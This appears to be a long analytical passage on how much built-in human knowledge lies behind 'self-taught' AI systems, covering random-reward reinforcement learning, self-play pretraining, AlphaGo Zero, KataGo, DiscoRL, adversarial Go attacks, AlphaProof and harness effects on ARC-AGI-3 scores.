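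These explanations are partly compatible. Clipping would explain how an uninformative reward can change a model at all, while contamination and strength would explain what the reward amplifies, whether memorised answers or a useful method. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. It also finds agreement that tests older than the model can make any reward look useful. The results on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, support this. The weak and false rewards changed scores on it by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

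### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Random rewards cannot teach mathematics, so their success made some researchers doubt that correct rewards teach it either. Shao and colleagues see their results as further support for the view in several earlier papers that reinforcement learning, at the scale of open research projects, brings out abilities the base model already has.

One way to test this is to give the base model many attempts at a problem. If it solves the problem in 20% of attempts, it has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 16. Training that raises the first-attempt score to 80% makes the model more reliable on a problem it could already solve. On this view, training only reranks answers that the base model could already produce.

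*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of many base models, argues the opposite, calling the effect "not merely reranking, but rather a genuine enhancement". The arithmetic experiment by Wu and colleagues supports this view, since correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance above what they considered the base model's ceiling. Shao and colleagues also found that correct and false rewards had different effects. With correct rewards, the model's use of code rose at first and then fell as its reasoning in ordinary language became more accurate, which they took as a sign that the model was learning something real.

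The line between reliability and ability is also less clear than the dispute suggests. If a base model gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, and 16 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem about 60% of the time. The training only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but as a result it can solve a problem that was practically out of reach before.

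Reinforcement learning is also not always the best way to improve a given base model. Guo and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights using reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, and it reached 47% on AIME. The same base model reached 72.6% when trained instead on solutions written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. Worked solutions helped this model a great deal, even though R1-Zero had improved without them.

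### Self-play from random weights

In September 2026, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) applied a much stricter version of "zero", using no pretrained model. The method starts with two small networks with random weights. A generator writes programs, and a learner tries to predict the programs' output one byte at a time. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and computers store text, images and sound as bytes. The question is whether practice on program output makes the learner better at predicting natural data that neither network has trained on.

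The programs are written in a tiny universal programming language. One program the generator found is `+[.++]`. The first plus sign raises a memory cell from 0 to 1. The brackets repeat what is inside them until the cell contains 0, the full stop outputs the number, and the two plus signs add 2. Numbers start again from 0 after 255, but adding 2 to an odd number always gives another odd number, so the cell never returns to 0. The program therefore outputs 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on until it reaches a limit.

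The generator needs a reward that favours useful programs. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but a program can achieve that by outputting random bytes. They settled on a measure of learning progress:

reward = | g · P(θ_past − θ_now) |

Here g is the gradient, which shows how to change the learner's weights so that it predicts this output better. The term in brackets is the change in the weights since the halfway point of training so far, and P rescales each weight as the learning algorithm does. Suppose there are only two weights, P has no effect, and recent training has moved the weights by (3, 0). A program whose output has a gradient of (2, 0) continues in that direction and earns 6. Noise with a gradient of (0, 2) earns 0, as does output that the learner already predicts perfectly, since the gradient is then zero.

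The researchers tested the learner on web text, computer code, images, melodies, speech and human DNA. Its errors fell steadily as they used more computing for self-play. The rates were broadly similar to those other researchers had found when training directly on each kind of data, except for DNA, where errors fell much faster. A learner can improve at a similar rate and still make more errors. The table gives results in bits per byte for small versions with about a million weights. Lower is better, and blind guessing scores 8.

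| Data | Full system | Rewards shuffled among programs | Random programs, no generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 5.96 | 7.75 |
| Images | 5.96 | 7.14 | 7.83 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 3.26 | 7.09 |
| DNA | 2.29 | 2.50 | 3.02 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The score for DNA is less impressive than it looks, because the data contains only eight symbols and a program that assigned them equal probability would score 3. The scores for text are far worse than a usable language model's. But the learner had not trained on any English, so any improvement over 8 must come from patterns that text shares with the output of programs, or from what the learner infers from the passage it is processing.

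The last column shows a baseline that samples programs at random from the same language, using a fixed distribution. This baseline also improved much more slowly than self-play in the larger experiments. A universal language was therefore not enough, and the generator had to find the useful programs in it. By round 512, the generator had found programs for the Fibonacci numbers and for geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. The researchers found none of these in 164 million random programs.

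The other baseline trained on hand-designed data, which consisted of sequences from random grammars (sets of rules for building sequences out of nested parts). It did better than self-play on text and code, which have the nested structure that the grammars assume, and worse on images, music and speech.

The results in the middle column resemble the findings on random rewards. Shuffling breaks the link between a program and its reward, but on web text the system still made about three quarters of its improvement over random programs. Something other than the reward must be responsible for that part. It may be the method for finding programs, which the designers also built, but the ablations change only the reward, so they can't confirm this.

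Cowsik and colleagues describe their set-up as "tabula rasa", and it comes closer to a blank slate than any of the other language models here. They still supplied a good deal:

- **The language.** It has eight basic instructions and ten macros, single symbols that stand for longer pieces of code. The macros came from patterns common in programs that people write, and early experiments suggested that they made self-play more efficient. One of them triples a number and puts the result in the next cell. The generator's program for 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 uses it. The random programs could use the same macros, so these don't explain the advantage over that baseline.
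- **The rules for running programs.** Every string of symbols runs without errors and stops within a set limit, so the generator never has to learn what a valid program looks like.
- **The reward.** The researchers chose it after trying several in small experiments. Their published comparison scores the alternatives on natural data, and if such scores guided the choice, natural data influenced the reward.
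- **The search for programs.** The system makes small changes to successful programs and keeps an archive sorted by length and by how deeply their loops are nested. It also replays old programs.
- **The settings.** Self-play offers no obvious way to choose the learning rate or the batch size. The team chose them, along with two other settings, by how well the learner predicted web text and DNA.
- **The networks.** Both are transformers, a design that researchers developed for human language.

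The researchers acknowledge that choosing settings this way leaks a little information about natural data. Because of this leak, the results for images, music and speech are better evidence of transfer than those for text and DNA. The training data itself was still entirely artificial.

The learner could also pick up tasks from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Given enough examples, it could reverse a string or look up an item in a list with almost 100% accuracy. The versions trained on random programs or grammars could not learn all six test tasks. A network that started from self-play also needed 28% less natural data to learn to predict images, and 35% less for audio, than one that started from random weights. Those figures don't count the computing used for self-play, and the difference in final accuracy was small.

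All the networks had fewer than 25 million weights, so nobody knows yet whether the results would hold for large models. Cowsik and colleagues don't expect self-play to replace natural data. Self-play may teach a network to notice repetition, nesting and arithmetic, but no amount of computing will teach it the capital of France. They write that such facts have to come from interaction with the world.

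## What built-in knowledge gains and what it costs

Defenders of the blank-slate claim can accept that AlphaGo Zero started with a good deal of built-in machinery and still point out that DeepMind's Go programs got stronger as it removed human knowledge from them. Hessel and colleagues write that human games, handcrafted features and built-in symmetries had "outlived their usefulness" in Go. If this pattern is general, the remaining built-in parts may be temporary aids that later systems will also drop.

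### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

The best evidence for this reply is AlphaGo Master, which used AlphaGo Zero's methods but added human games, handcrafted features and the rollouts of earlier versions. Its Elo rating was 4,858, compared with 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. With that gap, AlphaGo Zero would be expected to score about 87% against Master, and it won 89 of their 100 games.

However, this was the larger AlphaGo Zero, which trained for 40 days and had 40 residual blocks, twice as many as the three-day version. Silver and colleagues describe Master as having the same architecture, which could mean either size, without giving its training time. If Master was smaller or trained for less time, some of the 327 points come from those differences. The designers also removed the human games, the features and the rollouts together, so one of these may have helped Master while another held it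 back.

Master was 1,119 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, although it kept Lee's handcrafted features and rollouts. More than three quarters of the improvement from Lee to Zero therefore came with the human knowledge still in the program. The ratings are good evidence that a Go program can be at least as strong without this knowledge, but they do little to show that removing it made the program stronger.

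### The Bitter Lesson and Brooks's reply

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, makes a general argument from cases like this one. It has five premises:

1. AI researchers often try to build their own knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress by this route levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
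4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which uses more computation for search and learning.
5. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods for making discoveries, and leave out what people have already discovered.

Sutton's evidence comes from four fields. In chess, a program using deep search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and search combined with self-play succeeded in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features. These are strong cases, but Sutton chose them with hindsight and doesn't discuss any field where extra computation failed to help.

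Sutton also concedes in his second premise that built-in knowledge speeds up learning, so the dispute with critics such as Marcus is mainly about the long run. His vision example doesn't quite fit his conclusion. He advises researchers not to build in ideas about space or symmetries, but he notes that modern vision networks still use "certain kinds of invariances" and convolution, which is itself such an idea.

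About a week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human effort had moved elsewhere instead of disappearing. Convolution, for example, is a human design, and he thought a network would need vastly more computation to learn it for itself. People also choose the rest of the network's design and the training procedure, and they design special chips to run the trained networks.

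Training data can hide human effort too. Brooks describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, and they see red as red in most kinds of light. The network had no such ability built in. Engineers could collect and label enough images to teach it, but Brooks argues that this would build in knowledge as much as designing a colour-correction stage would. He wants researchers to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity and electricity.

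Brooks's list should also include the choice of problem. DeepMind's researchers picked games that have exact rules and allow unlimited practice, and they needed some expertise to see that their methods would suit these games.

Brooks's reply is a good objection to the idea that learning systems succeed without human help. It is a weaker objection to Sutton's advice, because some human work is useful for more tasks than other work. Labelled traffic signs help a system recognise traffic signs, while convolution has worked for photographs, Atari screens and Go boards. Brooks also warned that rising power use and slower progress in chips would make Sutton's approach impractical, but developers have since trained far larger systems, such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model, which has 671 billion weights.

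### How much Go knowledge saved KataGo

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, measured how much built-in knowledge helps in the short term. His program, KataGo, follows AlphaZero's method, starts from random play and uses no human games. It overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors. KataGo used about 1.4 processor-years of computation, roughly a fiftieth of ELF's 74. It then won 60% to 64% of the games in each of three 400-game matches against ELF.

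Part of the saving came from knowledge of Go. KataGo's input marks groups of stones with only one, two or three adjacent empty points, areas that are safe whatever the opponent does, and stones that a player could capture in a ladder. AlphaGo Zero learned about ladders very late in training, but KataGo's input included them from the first game. Wu also added two small rules that bring finished games to an end sooner.

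KataGo's training targets contain knowledge of Go as well. AlphaGo Zero's value estimate was trained on one fact per game, who won. KataGo also learns to predict who will own each point at the end of the game and the winning margin. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board caused the loss, so it takes many games of training to identify it. With ownership targets, the largest errors are in that corner, so training can correct the misjudgement directly.

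Wu measured each technique's effect by training a version that lacked only that technique for about two days, then estimating how much longer training would take to reach the same strength without it.

| Technique | What it does | Specific to Go? | Training time without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | Adds more detailed facts to learn from each game | Yes | 1.65 times as long |
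| Global pooling | Lets the network use information from the whole board at once | No | 1.60 |
| Go inputs and ending rules | Supplies facts about captures and safe areas, and shortens games | Yes | 1.55 |
| Varied search length | Searches a quarter of moves thoroughly and the rest briefly, so more games finish | No | 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | Adds another training target | No | 1.30 |
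| Forced tries with pruning | Makes the search test unusual moves, then removes the failures from the training targets | No | 1.25 |

Multiplying all six figures gives a speed-up of about 9.1, with the two Go-specific techniques contributing a factor of 2.6 and the four general ones a factor of 3.6. This assumes that the techniques work independently. Wu suspects that 9.1 is too low, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. Wu also attributes some of the remaining difference from ELF to engineering.

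The Go knowledge therefore helped, but less than the general improvements did. Wu concludes that AlphaZero succeeds without game-specific inputs but is "far from obsoleting them". The experiment measured only how fast the program learned, so a version without the Go knowledge might have caught up later. KataGo also shows that built-in knowledge and heavy computation can work well together. Sutton accepts that this is possible but thinks it is rare in practice.

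The two kinds of Go knowledge differ in how widely they could apply to other problems. An input that marks ladders is useless in chess, but Wu suggests that the idea behind the ownership targets could help wherever a result is the sum or combination of smaller results.

### Replacing the Atari settings

KataGo's experiments didn't test whether its Go knowledge would hurt its performance on another task. Hessel and colleagues measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of built-in settings in programs that play Atari games. They started with a program that adapted four settings to each game as it learned, then put back the usual fixed settings one at a time and compared the results on 57 games.

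| Usual fixed setting | Adaptive replacement | Which did better on Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 | Estimates rescaled to fit the size of the rewards | Fixed, clearly |
| One discount factor for every game | A discount factor that changes during training | Adaptive, slightly |
| Every action repeated four times | The program chooses how often to repeat, up to six times | Fixed, slightly |
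| Small grey images, four at a time | Full-colour images and a network with a memory | Adaptive |

The discount factor γ determines how many steps ahead the program looks, roughly 1/(1 − γ), so 0.99 gives 100 steps and 0.999 gives 1,000. The adaptive program's horizon grew to almost 1,000 steps or more in some games, such as *Robotank*, and shrank in others, such as *Surround*, so no single value would have suited both. Using no discount worked very badly overall, although it produced an exceptionally good score in *Bowling*.

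PopArt, the replacement for clipping, keeps large rewards larger than small ones. It tracks the average and spread of the program's returns, and the network predicts how many spreads the return from a situation will be above or below the average. With an average of 50 and a spread of 10, an output of 5 means an estimate of 50 + 10 × 5 = 100. If the average rises to 60 and the spread to 20, PopArt adjusts the last layer so that the output becomes 2 and the estimate is still 100.

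Using an adaptive method instead of reward clipping helped in games such as *Centipede*, where the program with clipping got stuck in a poor strategy, but clipping did better overall. Hessel and colleagues suspect that collecting rewards often, whatever their size, is a good strategy in many Atari games. If so, clipping contains useful knowledge about Atari that the adaptive method did not replace.

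On the 28 body-control tasks, for which the team had tuned neither program, the adaptive one did much better overall. It was at least as good on each of the ten tasks where the two programs differed most. The rewards in these tasks already lay between 0 and 1, so clipping can't have distorted them. The team switched all the settings together, so the test doesn't show which ones hurt performance.

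The adaptive parts also involved human design. The team chose the method for adjusting the discount, the limit of six repeats, and PopArt. These choices were less specific to Atari than the settings they replaced, and they transferred better to other tasks.

### A learning rule discovered by machine

A program that can adjust its own discount factor still follows a learning rule that people wrote. A Google DeepMind team (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) reported in *Nature* that a machine could discover the rule as well, using a method they call DiscoRL.

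People wrote the formula for DQN's training target. In DiscoRL, a separate neural network, the meta-network, supplies the targets. It starts with random weights, so its first learning rule is random too. Many agents play different games, and all learn from its targets. The system measures how well the agents play after learning and calculates how to change the meta-network so that they would earn more reward. Repeating this gradually improves the rule. The agents also make extra predictions that the designers gave no meaning, and some of these came to anticipate large rewards.

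The first version of the rules, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games, and the second, Disco103, came from 103 environments, including three-dimensional mazes and games with randomly generated levels. Oh and colleagues report that the rules outperformed or were competitive with the best existing algorithms on several demanding benchmarks. The rules also worked well in games not used to discover them, and they improved as the team added more games of greater variety.

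The designers still fixed a good deal:

- **The games.** People made all 103 environments and decided what earned a reward in each.
- **The goal.** The discovery process favoured rules that helped agents earn more reward.
- **The meta-network.** People chose its design, its inputs and the form of its output. According to Asystemoffields, in *disco-103*, a public conversion of the rule to other software, it has 754,778 weights. Its inputs include the agent's action scores, the rewards and "advantages", which measure how much better an action turned out than expected.
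- **The training loop.** In the same conversion, ordinary code stores past experience, limits the size of each change to the weights and repeats the updates a set number of times.
- **The agents.** People designed their networks and decided how long each agent would learn, from 20 million to 200 million steps.
- **The discovery method.** People also wrote the procedure that improved the meta-network.

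Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used the same discovery method on 16 artificial games instead of the human-made ones. Random neural networks determined their workings and rewards. Agents that learned with the resulting rule did better on average than agents with an untrained rule in each of the 26 test games. However, they did worse than DQN in all six human-made test games and worse than Disco103 in five of them.

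The experiment can't show how much human-made games matter, because its discovery process used only 225 million steps, compared with about 34 billion for Disco57. Human design also influenced the random games, since Gaspard kept only those that a variant of DQN could learn to play better than simple repeated actions, and built into each a hidden strategy that earned agents a better reward.

Gaspard's six human-made tasks were also an independent test of Disco103. DQN, an algorithm about ten years older, had a higher average score in four of them. In a lunar landing task, DQN scored 188 to Disco103's 94. Disco103 scored 874 to DQN's 409 in *Q\*bert* and was slightly ahead in *Seaquest*. The agents had small networks and learned for only 4 million steps, conditions very different from those in which Oh and colleagues discovered Disco103 using 103 games.

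In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) trained agents alongside partners that were also learning. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, agents trained by MAPPO, a human-designed method, scored 18.49 with their usual partners but only 2.99 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained by Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners. In a navigation task, Disco103 did worse than MAPPO in short training runs but better when training lasted eight times as long.

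### How Marcus's expectations turned out

In 2018 Marcus wrote, correctly at the time, that AlphaZero could not learn the rules of a new game and relied on programmers to supply them. He thought DeepMind was unlikely to do as well if it removed more of the built-in knowledge. He was partly wrong about the rules. Less than two years later, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported that MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero while searching with a model it had learned. Programmers still supplied the rules engine that ran its training games.

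Marcus also argued that tree search had little value in Atari, because short-term tactics were enough for most of the games. MuZero set a record on Atari using 50 simulations per decision, although longer searches improved its play far less than in Go. *MiniZero (2023)* found that training with fewer simulations worked better in *Gravitar*, while *Asterix*, *Private Eye* and *Surround* needed more. Marcus's claim was therefore too broad, though it fits some games.

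He was more accurate in expecting that a system for both board games and video games would need more machinery than either of DeepMind's earlier programs had. MuZero combines tree search like AlphaZero's with a learned model, which neither AlphaZero nor DQN had. It has more general-purpose machinery, but less of its knowledge is specific to one game.

Marcus's prediction about convolution is harder to judge. He predicted that matching DeepMind's Go results with a similar amount of training would require convolution or an equivalent. Transformers, which don't rely on convolution, now play chess at grandmaster level, so strong play at a board game doesn't require it. But the chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues built learned from Stockfish instead of its own games, so it doesn't test Marcus's prediction. KataGo suggests that convolution alone was a limitation in Go, since it learned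 faster once its network could also use information from the whole board.

Marcus also suspected that DeepMind's Go program would need retraining for a board of a different size, but the general method can train one network to play on several sizes. Wu varied the board size and some of the rules while training KataGo, and its network learned to play on boards from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19.

### Speed, final performance and breadth

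Knowledge that suits a task usually makes learning faster, as the Go inputs and ownership targets did for KataGo. Its effect on final performance is less predictable. Without human games, AlphaGo Zero did better than Master, but Atari programs with clipped rewards were still ahead at the end of training. How much built-in knowledge narrows the range of tasks a system does well depends on how specific that knowledge is. Settings chosen for Atari did badly on control tasks, while more general ways of adapting those settings carried over well.

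Whether the extra speed is worth the loss of breadth depends largely on how much time and risk learning from experience involves. If KataGo's Go-specific techniques sped up training by a factor of 2.6 throughout, its 19-day run would have taken about seven weeks without them. A team with enough computers might accept that in return for a method that also works for chess, since losing a practice game does almost no harm. Marcus gives the example of a baby ibex on a cliff, which is better off with a small set of inborn abilities than with a more flexible brain that has to learn from life-threatening mistakes.

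## What the results show about generality

Silver and Hassabis hoped that methods like AlphaGo Zero's would also help with scientific problems such as protein folding. The reasoning behind this hope is roughly:

1. Go is among the hardest domains for AI.
2. AlphaGo Zero's method used nothing specific to Go beyond its rules.
3. Therefore the method should work in other hard domains.

Both premises are close to the wording of the *Nature* paper. Silver and colleagues conclude that their approach works "even in the most challenging of domains", given no knowledge of the domain "beyond basic rules". But the conclusion needs the further assumption that a method that succeeds in one hard domain will succeed in others that are no harder. This assumption is plausible only if the domains are hard in the same way.

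### What makes Go hard

The number of possible Go positions, about 10^170, is by itself weak evidence for the first premise, though people often cite it. A stack of 106 numbered cards has about as many possible orders, and a child can sort it. Go is hard because nobody knows a simple rule for telling which of two positions is better, and because a mistake may not matter until 100 moves later. Silver and colleagues are more careful about this in their introduction than in their conclusion. In the introduction, they describe Go as one of the most challenging domains "in terms of human intellect" and explain that such domains require precise lookahead through a vast number of possibilities.

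Go is difficult, but other games are difficult in different ways. Marcus mentions the strategy game *Civilization*, where players make decisions under uncertainty and weigh investment against defence, and *Diplomacy*, where they have to form coalitions. Charades requires acting skill and a sense of what other people are thinking. AlphaGo Zero never had to infer what its opponent knew or work out what counted as winning.

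Go is also unusually easy in some ways, because its rules are exact and practice games are simple to generate. Most people find tidying a kitchen much easier than Go, but nobody has written a program that encodes the rules of tidying one. So the first premise is true of one kind of difficulty, and the method may not work in a domain that people find easy.

### Three meanings of "general"

The second premise is roughly true if the other hard domains are board games. The best evidence is the AlphaZero paper, in which the same algorithm learned chess, shogi and Go. Silver and colleagues call it "a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm", which could mean at least three things.

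| What is general | What stays the same | What a new task requires |
|---|---|---|
| One trained agent | The weights | A description of the task, or some experience of it |
| One algorithm | The learning procedure and most settings | New rules and a new input format, then training from random weights |
| One recipe | The overall approach | People who redesign some of the parts |

AlphaZero is general in the second sense. Each game had its own network, so nothing the chess network learned helped the shogi network. Marcus adds that even a small change of goal, such as trying to lose at Go, might require retraining the program. A person who knows Go could immediately try to lose, and could also answer questions about the position, such as whether black has more stones than white.

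Protein folding shows how much the third sense can include. DeepMind later predicted protein structures with great accuracy, as Jumper, Evans and colleagues described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). But AlphaFold used neither self-play nor tree search, and it learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment, the kind of human data that AlphaGo Zero had done without. Its success is evidence that deep networks are widely useful, but it provides little evidence about AlphaGo Zero's way of training them.

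### Marcus's limit and the paper's own

Marcus thinks the results in Go, chess and shogi support a claim about one class of games, which share five properties.

| Property | Meaning | An activity without it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player | One opponent | *Diplomacy*, which has seven players |
| Zero-sum | One side's gain is the other's loss | A business partnership |
| Deterministic | A move always has the same result | Backgammon, which uses dice |
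| Discrete | Separate moves and positions | Steering a car |
| Perfect information | Both players see everything | Poker |

His reason is that DeepMind started with a successful program and removed as much built-in machinery as it could. If that works for a narrow category of tasks, he argues, one can conclude that the remaining machinery is enough for that category, and probably less and less adequate for tasks further from it.

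MuZero later showed that related methods can work beyond this limit. It played Atari games, which have one player and no opponent. But its designers had to replace part of AlphaZero to make this possible, so MuZero is stronger evidence that the overall approach is general than that a single algorithm is.

Marcus also complains that the *Nature* paper supplied "No hedges or statements on the limits of scope". That is true of the conclusion, which he quotes in full, but in the Methods, Silver and colleagues write that their approach is "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information". Specialists would have found this, but readers who stopped at the conclusion would have missed it. The phrase "most directly" also leaves open how well the method would work on other problems.

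### How much one success should change a belief

The effect of the supplied parts on the argument is easier to see with numbers. The ones below are invented. Suppose someone starts out 20% confident that AlphaGo Zero's method will work in most hard domains, including those without a rulebook. Bayes' rule shows how the Go result should change that confidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

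The likelihood ratio compares how probable the result was if the belief is true with how probable it was if the belief is false. A confidence of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

If the program really had started with nothing, a broadly capable method might have had a 90% chance of mastering Go and a narrow one only 10%. Mastering Go would then multiply the odds that the method is broadly capable by 9, from 0.25 to 2.25, raising confidence from 20% to about 69%.

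With the help of the rules engine, the search and the network that suited the board, a method that works only for board games would also have had a good chance of succeeding, perhaps 60%. The ratio therefore falls to 1.5, the new odds are 0.375, and confidence rises to about 27%.

The Go, chess and shogi results aren't independent, so it would be a mistake to apply the ratio again for chess and once more for shogi, which would bring the total to about 46%. Once a method has mastered Go, even someone who thinks it works only for board games should expect it to do well at chess and shogi, so those successes hardly distinguish the two views. Success at something very different from a board game would count for more.

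The same three results still very strongly support the narrower claim that the method works for two-player games of perfect information. People can agree about which parts were supplied and still disagree about the ratio. For example, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about how much AlphaGo Zero showed.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

Even in Go, the method left weaknesses that an opponent could exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it doesn't play Go well in general.

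The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo keeps treating the ring as safe until it is too late to save. People can learn the trick too. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, had used it to win 14 of 15 games without help from a computer during play.

KataGo had a perfect rules engine, extra inputs about captures and millions of practice games. Its weakness with rings of stones probably persisted despite these advantages because a program that plays itself practises only the positions it tends to reach. If both sides misjudge rings in the same way, neither learns to exploit the other's mistake.

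In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three later defences, with limited success. The first trained the program on positions that people had constructed to show the weakness, which put some human knowledge of Go back into it. The second trained it repeatedly against new attackers. The third replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, since a network that works with small neighbourhoods might well have trouble judging a large ring. Some of these defences stopped the old attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the effective new attacks were again variations on the ring, so the weakness doesn't come from convolution alone.

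These experiments show that a self-taught program can be far stronger than any person in normal games and still have a weakness that an amateur can exploit. This happened even though Go has exact rules and allows unlimited practice, so it is likely to be a bigger problem in domains that have neither. The experiments didn't include AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind has not released, so nobody outside the company can test whether it has the same weakness.

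### Mathematics and the Lean proof checker

The best evidence that AlphaZero's approach can work outside games comes from mathematics. In 2024 DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which combines AlphaZero's method with a pretrained language model. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Lean does for AlphaProof what the rules engine does for AlphaGo Zero. A position lists the known facts and the goals still to prove. Suppose the facts are that a = 2m and b = 2n, and the goal is to prove that a + b is even. One possible move is to propose m + n as half of a + b. Lean accepts this as a legal step and computes the next position, where the goal is to show that a + b = 2(m + n). Routine algebra proves this, leaving no goals and completing the proof. If the program had proposed m + 2n instead, the algebra would have failed. Lean also lets the program go back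 and try another move any number of times.

AlphaProof fits the third meaning of "general", because DeepMind kept the approach and rebuilt much of what surrounded it. In Go, self-play automatically provides an opponent of the right strength. A mathematical problem has no opponent, so the team needed a huge supply of problems, and had another model produce about 80 million in Lean from roughly a million that people had written. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. People translated the problems into Lean first, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system in detail.

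*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions two of the year's results: OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with an outside force, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's model Claude. Both proofs are computer-checked. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). No person could check that many lines by hand, so an exact checker was essential.

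These results are strong evidence that such methods can work outside games. One proof checker covers a very large part of mathematics, whereas DeepMind needed separate rules for Go, chess and shogi. But the systems behind the 2026 proofs started with a great deal of human mathematics from pretraining, so their results don't show what a method could do with only the rules.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement means what they intended. This is fairly easy for a famous conjecture because mathematicians agreed on the definitions long ago, but nobody has a comparable definition of a fair settlement or a well-run hospital.

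*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives two conditions for automating a domain with current reasoning models. The base model needs enough knowledge of the domain, and the domain has to provide exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Mathematics meets both conditions.

### ARC-AGI-3 and games without instructions

The foundation designed its ARC-AGI-3 test, launched in March 2026, to make the first condition harder to meet. Each game is new, and players receive no instructions. They see a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares and have at most seven kinds of action, including undoing a move and clicking on a square. They must discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and assume only basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and other agents. The score depends on how many actions a player needs on each level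 relative to people who are new to the game. A system gets 100% only if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

People could solve all the games, but the best AI systems scored below 1% in March. By November, the best models' official scores were close to the maximum, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The scores depend on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The alternative, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table combines the official results with the Standard scores that ARC Prize and Faisal report.

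| Model | Standard harness | Highest official score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the standard set-up, which discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, as The Decoder explains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how much Sol improved when it could keep its reasoning and condense old material. In the standard set-up, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

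The Provider Adapter doesn't count as built-in knowledge of the games by the replacement test, because nobody would have to change it for a different game, or even for a task that isn't a game. It is a form of memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter on and reasoning off, much higher than it scored without the adapter at its highest reasoning setting.

Other harnesses come closer to telling the model how to play. Schema, for example, has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema and 13.33% without it. The comparison favours Schema a little, since the team reran Sol at a higher setting on games where it had scored below 80 and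 kept the better score. Schema's designers could also study the public games in advance.

Help that suits one game may be useless in another. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one public game by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed around a few such games. On a different game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. Tufa Labs, which won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, had found earlier in the year that hand-crafted tools made its agent worse, according to ARC Prize.

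Newer models need less of this help, partly because they build their own tools. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the model could run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze game with guards, then added rules for combat and the guards' patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what it saw. Astra thus wrote a rules engine for a game nobody had explained to it, whereas AlphaGo Zero had been given the rules of its game. ARC Prize's engine still determined what happened in the maze game and who won.

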